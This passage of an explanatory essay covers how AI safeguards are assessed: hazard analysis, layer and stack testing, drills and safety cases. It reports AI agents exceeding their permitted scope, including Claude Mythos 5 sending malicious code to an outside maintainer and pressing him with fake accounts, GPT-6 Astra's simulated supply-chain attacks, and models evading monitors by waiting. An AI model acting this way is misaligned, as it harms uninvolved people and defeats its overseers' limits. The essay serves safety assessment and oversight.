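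Developers also learn which safeguards they need by using partial ones, and a developer that waited for a complete set might never find out. OpenAI's imperfect monitoring produced the alert that led the company to discover its own agents' part in the attack. OpenAI's disclosure then led Anthropic to find the break-ins by Claude models, and both companies built better protections.

That is a good argument for using partial safeguards and publishing what goes wrong. It is weaker for failures too severe for anyone to learn from afterwards, and it assumes that people act on what they learn. On 27 June, OpenAI's staff learned that agents were misusing the shared service, but the evaluation continued. OpenAI now expects its on-call teams to pause the work if they can't establish within 30 minutes that a severe alert from its monitors is a false alarm. The June alert was not a false alarm, so under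 the new rule the evaluation should have stopped two weeks before the attack on Hugging Face.

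## How the limits of safeguards are assessed and stated

OpenAI and Anthropic learned of the worst gaps in their 2026 evaluations after agents had got through them. An assessor tries to find such gaps in advance and to tell people which ones remain. The assessor starts with the whole system and its surroundings, because starting with the safeguard would mostly show how well it does what it was designed to do.

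### Hazard analysis

Bloomfield and Rushby describe traditional safety engineering as eight steps. Engineers first describe the system's surroundings, then what the system should do there. The third step is hazard analysis, the search for ways the system could cause harm. Engineers then write safety requirements, check that these deal with every hazard, specify how the system will work, verify that the finished product meets the requirements, and set out an overall argument that it is safe.

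Bloomfield and Rushby think the most important steps, and the most likely to go wrong, are the hazard analysis, the check on the requirements and the overall argument. They point out that "guaranteed safe AI," an ambitious research proposal, explicitly covers three of the eight steps but none of these.

HAZOP, which the chemical company ICI developed in the 1960s, shows how the search works. At the laboratory, a technician, a freezer engineer and somebody from the supplier could do it in an afternoon:

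1. They divide the system into parts and choose one, such as the command that puts a freezer into maintenance mode.
2. They write down what that part should do: put one empty freezer into maintenance mode when a technician asks, and return it to normal afterwards.
3. They apply each guideword on a standard list, such as "more" or "late," to that intention and ask what it would mean for the part to deviate in that way.
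4. For each deviation, they ask what could cause it, what harm would follow, and what would prevent that harm at present.
5. Where the present protection is too weak, they write a new requirement and name someone to carry it out.

Their worksheet for the maintenance command might include these lines:

| Guideword | Deviation | Harm | New requirement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Other than | The command goes to a full freezer | Samples thaw | A technician confirms that the freezer is empty |
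| More | The command goes to several freezers | The spare freezer cannot hold all the samples | The software accepts one freezer at a time |
| No | The command to return to normal never arrives | Staff refill a warm freezer | A timer alerts staff after 12 hours |
| As well as | The command also silences the temperature alarm | Nobody notices the warming | The laboratory fits a separate alarm |
| Late | Defrosting starts after staff have gone home | Nobody can move the samples | Maintenance starts only in working hours |

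None of the assistant's three safeguards would prevent any of these. A careless technician could also cause all of them without the assistant, so the analysis improves the laboratory whether or not it keeps the assistant. The team then examines the new requirements in the same way, because a protection can create new hazards.

The results go into a hazard log, a running list that records who is responsible for each hazard and whether they have dealt with it. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (*Clear, Compelling Arguments*, 2026) think AI developers are well placed to keep such logs because they already publish evaluations and describe risks when they release a model.

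HAZOP examines one part at a time, so it can miss harm from interactions among parts. And a team without a freezer engineer might not know that maintenance mode silences the alarm.

Developers of general-purpose models do not know where customers will use them, so Bloomfield and Rushby conclude that whoever builds the application has to do the early steps, including the hazard analysis. But the laboratory knows its freezers and not how the model tends to fail, while the model's developer has the opposite problem. Bloomfield and Rushby suggest that developers work through some representative applications in detail. These should include everyday ones, because a minor risk can become intolerable when a model repeats it on a vast scale.

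### Testing one layer at a time

An assessor who has a list of hazards can test the safeguards meant to address them. Testing one safeguard by itself takes few resources, gives its miss rate, and shows which part to repair. OpenAI regression-tested GPT-6 Astra by rerunning jailbreaks from earlier testing periods, then used automated attackers to look for new ones. The reruns can reveal only the return of a known weakness.

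Testers can also measure how much work it takes to break a safeguard. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, times its own staff as they search for a universal jailbreak. The Department for Science, Innovation & Technology's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* reports that in 2025 this time rose from minutes to several hours between model generations, a roughly 40-fold increase, though every system could still be bypassed. This measure suits safeguards that face determined attackers, but the result depends on the attackers' tools. In February 2026, AISI introduced an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems, so hours of human effort may now be a poor guide to how much work an attack takes.

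A safeguard can also pass under one set of conditions and fail under another. AISI tested the filtering of training data in biological models whose weights anyone can download. In October 2026 it found that the filtering was effective and selective, but not necessarily durable if the model is trained further. An assessor who tested only the original models would have missed this possible weakness, which matters because the users of most concern are those who would retrain the model.

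Testing monitors raises a similar problem. Researchers have a model play the attacker, and AISI warned in November 2026 that the choice of attack policy (the attacker's strategy) can make the results misleading. For example, a monitor that catches a model attacking at every opportunity may miss one that waits until an attack would look like ordinary work.

### Testing the assembled stack

In July 2025, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) examined ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that operates a computer for its user. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) reports that the CAISI team found two new security flaws but at first thought OpenAI's other protections made them useless to an attacker. The team then combined the flaws with an agent hijacking attack, in which hidden instructions take over an AI agent. The combined attack worked about half the time. It could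 have let an attacker control the computer the agent was using and impersonate the user on websites where they had logged in.

Testers who examined only the model would have missed the two flaws, and those who examined only the conventional software might have dismissed them as harmless. Testing the assembled product exposes harmful combinations of flaws like these. It also measures the joint miss rate directly, so testers don't have to assume that the layers fail independently.

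A good result for a whole stack of safeguards does not show which layer produced it. An attack may fail because of one layer when the others would have let it through. The developer could then remove or weaken that layer in the next version without realising how much depended on it.

### Testing with a layer removed

To measure what a layer contributes, testers can switch it off and repeat the test. Suppose the full stack misses 2 of 1,000 harmful requests. Without the classifier it misses 300, and without the rule gate it still misses 2. The classifier therefore stops 298 requests that the other layers would miss, while the rule gate adds no protection on these requests. The rule gate may still be essential for other hazards, such as an order for 500 freezers.

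Testers also remove safeguards to learn what the model itself would do, which can be dangerous. In July 2026, AISI ran a cyber evaluation with the developers' classifiers off and internet access on, to measure what a capable attacker could achieve. On 28 July its security monitoring detected data leaving a test system through Tor, an anonymity network. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) reports that, in the worst incident, Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a software project run by a real person with no connection to the test, and created several fake accounts to press that person into accepting it.

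#### The September 2026 test of GPT-6 Astra

AISI ran its next test of this behaviour entirely in simulation. In *Evaluating Whether GPT-6 Astra Performs Unsanctioned Supply-Chain Attacks*, Souly, Fronsdal and colleagues (2026) gave the model difficult hacking exercises with a permitted target. A supply-chain attack corrupts software that the victim will later install. Nobody asked the model to carry out such an attack, and the software projects it could attack were outside the permitted area.

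The researchers had a model write 100 scenarios. Most began with a summary of the work so far, in which many attempts had failed and internet access seemed to be on by accident. A second model, usually Claude Opus 5, simulated the computers and people Astra dealt with. The researchers ran each scenario five times, for up to 200 turns, with OpenAI's cyber classifiers off.

Astra delivered malicious code, the last stage of the attack, in 29.2% of runs. The rates for OpenAI's earlier models were 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol and zero for GPT-5.5, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026). These figures include runs in which the simulated project owner rejected the code.

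In the ten scenarios that had most often provoked attacks, Astra reached the last stage in 26 of 50 runs. This fell to 4 of 49 when the researchers clarified the instructions by adding a sentence saying that anything not listed was out of scope. In the same ten scenarios, Astra asked for permission to take a specific action in 82% of runs. An automatic reply always told it to use its best judgement, and Astra treated that reply as permission in 44% of runs.

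#### What the result shows about the released model

The result refutes the claim that Astra will reliably stay within its permitted scope without other protection. It does not mean that the released product attacks software projects in 29.2% of hacking tasks, because OpenAI designed the missing classifiers to block this behaviour. Souly and colleagues think they would probably have blocked much of it. The rate for the protected system would be roughly:

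rate of attempted attacks × share of those attempts that the classifiers miss

If the classifiers missed 5% of the attempts, about 1.5% of runs would end in an attack, rising to 14.6% if they missed half. AISI did not measure what share of attempts the classifiers miss. The calculation is also approximate, because a blocked model may look for another way to do the same thing.

Several other features of the test make the 29.2% figure hard to apply elsewhere. The scenarios were far from typical use, since the researchers wrote them to resemble earlier incidents. However, some runs reached the turn limit while the model was still trying to create a fake account, so longer runs might have produced more attacks. The test also covered only one kind of misbehaviour.

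Astra often noticed that its surroundings might be simulated, and sometimes gave this as a reason to attack. Souly and colleagues think this may explain part of the increase over earlier models. But Astra also attacked targets it had earlier described as probably real, and some of its evidence for a simulation was wrong. In one case it dismissed a 64-character code as fake because it counted only 63 characters.

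The models ranked the other way round in OpenAI's own tests. In a simulation of 54,218 tasks from the company's internal programming work, Astra received 34 flags for serious misbehaviour (about one per 1,600 tasks) and Sol received 73 (about one per 740), according to Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*. Both rankings can be correct, because which model is safer depends on the task. A model may behave better than its predecessor in ordinary programming and worse in a difficult hacking exercise where every permitted approach has failed.

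#### Asking the model instead

Asking a model what it would do is easier than testing it, but the answers can be badly misleading. Järviniemi and colleagues returned Claude Mythos 5 to the moment before its July attack, again in simulation, and added up to 16 pieces of information indicating that its target was a real person outside the exercise. The more they added, the more often the model acknowledged, when asked, that an attack would be out of scope and would harm somebody. Yet when it resumed the task with all 16, it continued the attack in every run. When the researchers also added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK," it attacked in 3 of 25 runs.

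Six of the seven models in this experiment often attacked in cases where they said an attack would do harm. Claude Opus 5.5 was the exception, possibly in part because it more often suspected that somebody was testing its alignment.

#### A hardened network with no defenders

In December 2026, AISI published results from Zero Energy, a simulated company network with strong security and no planted weaknesses. According to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026), GPT-6 Astra and the newer GPT-6.2 Astra took control of the target systems in every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol always failed. A typical successful run with GPT-6.2 Astra cost $168 and took 15.4 hours.

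The models in this test had no safeguards. The network's computers had automatic protection, but there was no security team to respond to an intrusion. One Windows security feature was off because it did not work well in the simulation. A configuration mistake also gave the models a better starting position than AISI had intended.

AISI listed these limits with the result. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre added that the test did not prove that a model could reliably break into any well-protected organisation or evade a capable security team. It still advised organisations to reconsider their risk assessments. The missing security team could have changed the outcome, because fifteen hours is a long time for an intruder to go unnoticed.

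### Rehearsing a severe event

An exercise tests the people and equipment that have to respond after the ordinary protections have failed. Staff talk through an imaginary emergency in a tabletop exercise and carry out the response in a drill. American nuclear power stations must hold a full emergency exercise every two years. Netflix went further in the early 2010s with Chaos Monkey, a program that shut down the company's servers at random during working hours to make sure its service could survive the loss.

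The laboratory could hold a drill one Saturday by warming the sensor in a freezer that holds no real samples. Suppose the separate alarm sounds at 10:00, the technician on call answers at 10:25, and she arrives at 11:30 to find the spare freezer full of old stock. She finishes clearing it and moving the contents of the warm freezer at 14:45, 45 minutes after real samples would have begun to thaw.

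Every device worked in this drill, so testing the alarm and the spare freezer separately would not have revealed the problem. The laboratory can fix it by keeping the spare empty.

An AI developer could run a drill in which staff discover that an agent has copied passwords and scheduled jobs on other machines. Staff would have to revoke its access everywhere, find what it left behind, and restore an earlier version of anything it had altered. The developer could also replay a real alert, such as the one OpenAI's responders received on 27 June, without telling the on-call team how it ended. That would test whether the team follows the company's new 30-minute rule.

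Exercises tend to make the people who take part look better prepared than they are. Staff who know the date will answer the telephone faster, and organisers rarely rehearse two emergencies at once. A drill also prepares people best for the event in its script. Varying the cause while keeping the symptoms the same gives them practice in responding before they know what has gone wrong.

### Safety cases

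A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Hazard logs, test results and drill reports cannot settle that question without such an argument. The British nuclear industry formally introduced safety cases in 1965, as Feakins and colleagues note. Other industries adopted them after accidents that following the design rules had not prevented.

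*Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) divides a safety case into objectives, arguments, evidence and scope. The developer writes the case, somebody else reviews it, and it then goes to decision-makers, such as a company board or a regulator. They are supposed to assume that the system is unsafe until the argument convinces them otherwise. A case that proves the developer followed a respected procedure must also explain why that procedure makes the system safe.

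In Buhl and colleagues' sketch, the objective is to keep the annual chance of an event that kills at least 1,000 people below one in ten million. The argument is that the model is not capable enough to cause such an event. The evidence includes a study of the risks, evaluations of dangerous capabilities, and reports from outside testers.

The sketch also covers only a year of expected improvement in how people prompt the model and connect it to tools, and a limited amount of further training. When the model passes those limits, the developer needs a new case. Tests alone fall far short of supporting a probability as low as one in ten million, so the case depends mostly on the argument that the capabilities tested are the ones that matter.

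Critics have long complained that safety cases can themselves produce false assurance. In 2006 a Nimrod, a British military aircraft that had a safety case, caught fire over Afghanistan and all 14 people on board died. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review in 2009 found that the people preparing the case had assumed the Nimrod was safe anyway because it had flown for so long, and that they had left about 40% of the hazards open and another 30% unclassified. Nobody had made sure that the work in the hazard log was complete.

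There is little direct evidence about how well safety cases work. Buhl and colleagues report that practitioners mostly consider them effective, but practitioners would probably have said the same about the Nimrod aircraft's safety case before the fire.

### Assurance 2.0 and defeaters

Bloomfield and Rushby developed Assurance 2.0 to bring more scepticism to safety cases. Its central tool is the defeater, a recorded doubt about any part of the case. For example, "the technician may approve requests without reading them" is a defeater for the claim that confirmation prevents mistakes. The developer must refute each defeater with an argument and evidence, or openly accept it as residual risk. Defeaters stay in the file, so a later reviewer with the same doubt can see how the developer answered it.

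The method also requires every claim to follow logically from the claims beneath it. If a developer argues that an assistant is safe because each of its tools is safe, the case needs a further claim that safe tools remain safe in combination. The freezer software and its alarm show why somebody might doubt that claim. To resist their own optimism, writers can also start from the claim that the system is unsafe and try to refute it.

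Bloomfield and Rushby consider a case finished only when its conclusion is "indefeasible," meaning that the assessors cannot conceive of any new information that would change their judgement. This prevents people from stopping while they still have doubts, but it does not protect against failures they have not imagined. The laboratory's director had no doubts about the freezers because it had not occurred to her that the assistant might defrost them. The method therefore depends on the hazard analysis and on reviewers who know things that the writers of the case do not.

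Bloomfield and Rushby recommend writing separate counter-cases, which argue that the system is not safe. They also want a short statement for users that explains why the system is safe and where and how to use it, because full cases are often too long for customers to read.

### A short safety case for the laboratory

After the accident, the laboratory carries out the new requirements and repeats its drill. It might then summarise its case for using the assistant like this:

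| Part of the case | Content |
|---|---|
| Claim | A mistaken command from the assistant will not destroy the samples in any freezer |
| Scope | The present version of the assistant and its present tools, on weekdays from 8:00 to 18:00, with a technician in the building. The claim covers mistakes but not sabotage by staff or outsiders |
| Evidence | An engineer read the freezer software's code and confirmed that it requires a technician's approval and accepts one freezer at a time. The separate alarm sounded in 12 tests out of 12. In the second drill, a technician moved one freezer's contents in 70 minutes, and samples take four hours to thaw |
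| Assumptions | The spare freezer is empty and cold. Somebody hears the alarm |
| Untested failures | Two freezers warming at once, a power cut longer than the alarm's battery lasts, and any new version of the assistant |

One of the three defeaters a reviewer raises is that the technician may approve requests without looking at them, so the case can't rely on approval alone. The laboratory answers that the alarm and the spare freezer would still save the samples.

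The reviewer then objects that 12 successful tests prove little, since an alarm that fails one time in five would pass all 12 about 7% of the time. The laboratory can't refute this, so it buys a second alarm from another manufacturer and tests both every week.

Finally, the reviewer asks what would happen if two freezers warmed at once. The software prevents the assistant from causing this by itself, but an ordinary breakdown could coincide with a mistaken command. A second spare freezer would cost £8,000, and the director decides against it. She signs beside the residual risk and sets a date to reconsider.

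The case does not cover weapons, which need a separate case. It also does not cover the assistant working at weekends. A director who wants that has to argue for it separately, and can see from the scope that nobody has done so yet.

### Criticism of frontier AI safety cases

Feakins and colleagues support safety cases but argue that AI researchers use the term without following much of the method. They object mainly that most published work starts with a finished model and tests whether it is safe to release. In aerospace, they write, an engine is safe to use because of engineering decisions made throughout its development, and testing is only one step in the argument. A proper safety case would begin before training, with choices such as what data to leave out, and continue until the developer retires the model.

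Feakins and colleagues also find weaknesses in the arguments themselves. One published template cites evidence for the claim that a system poses no risk of a new kind of cyberattack, but gives no argument connecting the evidence to the claim. Another influential framework covers only catastrophes, defined as billions of dollars in damage or thousands of deaths. They ask whether a flaw in a model's goals then counts as a hazard only when it threatens that much harm, and who decides. They warn that without systematic work on hazards, a safety case can become "paper safety," a document used to rubber-stamp a decision already made.

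Buhl and colleagues had anticipated part of this. They used release as their main example but noted that safety cases might also inform the decision to begin a training run, and that some industries write the case before building the system and keep updating it. They presented their sketch as an illustration and did not claim it would be sufficient.

The comparison with aerospace also has limits. Engineers understand how a change to a turbine blade affects an engine, but AI developers often can't predict how a change in training will affect behaviour, so they have to rely more on testing. This is a reason to expect less confidence from their safety cases, but it doesn't justify starting them later.

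Some of the remedies that Feakins and colleagues propose are also open to question. For example, they suggest that a developer might accept as residual risk any covert actions that remain after the training that OpenAI and Apollo Research tested. But the model may have recognised some of the tests, so more covert actions could remain than the score implies.

They also recommend a principle from British safety law, under which an organisation must keep reducing a risk until further reductions would cost grossly more than they are worth. They suggest that this principle helps when the possible harm is the end of humanity, which would otherwise make the calculated risk infinite. It is hard to see how it would help, since no cost is disproportionate to an infinite harm.

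Other critics doubt safety cases altogether. Feakins and colleagues report the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt's view that safety cases have bad "epistemic effects," and that developers should concentrate on collecting evidence. Bowen and co-authors object that a developer would need only one convincing case and could then stop testing. Feakins and colleagues reply that the purpose of a safety case is to collect evidence about risks throughout development, and that no safety-critical industry stops evaluating a system on release. This answers the objections to safety cases as engineers intend them, but a company that has spent months arguing for a release will still be tempted to write a convincing case and leave out the doubts.

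### What happens when an assessor finds a gap

A developer that learns of a gap can restrict the system's use, add protection, accept the risk or stop. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (METR, 2025), which compares the safety policies of twelve companies, reports that every policy in METR's original 2024 study used capability thresholds, such as the ability to help people develop biological weapons. A threshold marks the point at which a company needs stronger safeguards. It is much harder to commit in advance to what the company will do if those safeguards are not ready.

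Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy used to include a pledge to pause development if the company lacked adequate safeguards. Version 3.0, which took effect in February 2026, dropped it. Semafor reported that Anthropic would no longer pause if it did not have a significant lead over a competitor.

One argument for dropping the pledge is that if one careful company stops while others continue, the most capable models may come from developers with weaker safeguards. But a gap in safeguards is just as dangerous when a rival is close behind, and several companies could each use the others as a reason to continue. Anthropic still paused some evaluations and training environments after the incidents of summer 2026, but without the pledge, outsiders have less to hold the company to.

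In September 2026, OpenAI proposed that developers prepare safety cases before frontier training runs. This would partly address the complaint about timing. It would also cover the period of the July attack on Hugging Face, when one of the models involved was still unreleased. However, a safety case written before training cannot include tests of the finished model, so it would have to rely on containment, monitoring and agreed points at which to stop and reassess.

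OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra with its classifiers and access limits in place, but later shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Reuters, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, reported that GPT-6.1 Astra had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests. Punto Informatico's *GPT-6 Astra può eseguire attacchi supply chain* connects the decision to shelve it with concern that existing protections might not be enough for future models. Without a published safety case for either model, outsiders can't tell what level of risk OpenAI accepted for GPT-6 Astra and refused for GPT-6.1 Astra.

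Outside assessors can reduce this dependence on the developer's word if they get enough access. AISI could switch off Astra's classifiers and read its full reasoning only because OpenAI let it. AISI has also opened itself to independent review, by sharing the records of its own July incident with METR. Assessors who see only the model a company is about to release will miss what happens during training and internal testing, where the 2026 break-ins began.

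Embedded assessors, who work inside the company, could see more of this. Anthropic committed to having them in September 2026, and OpenAI pledged to do the same. Their value will depend on whether they can choose what to examine, publish what they find, and keep their position after an unwelcome result. If they need the company's permission to publish, the public will get little more than the company's own account, even if the assessors can see everything.
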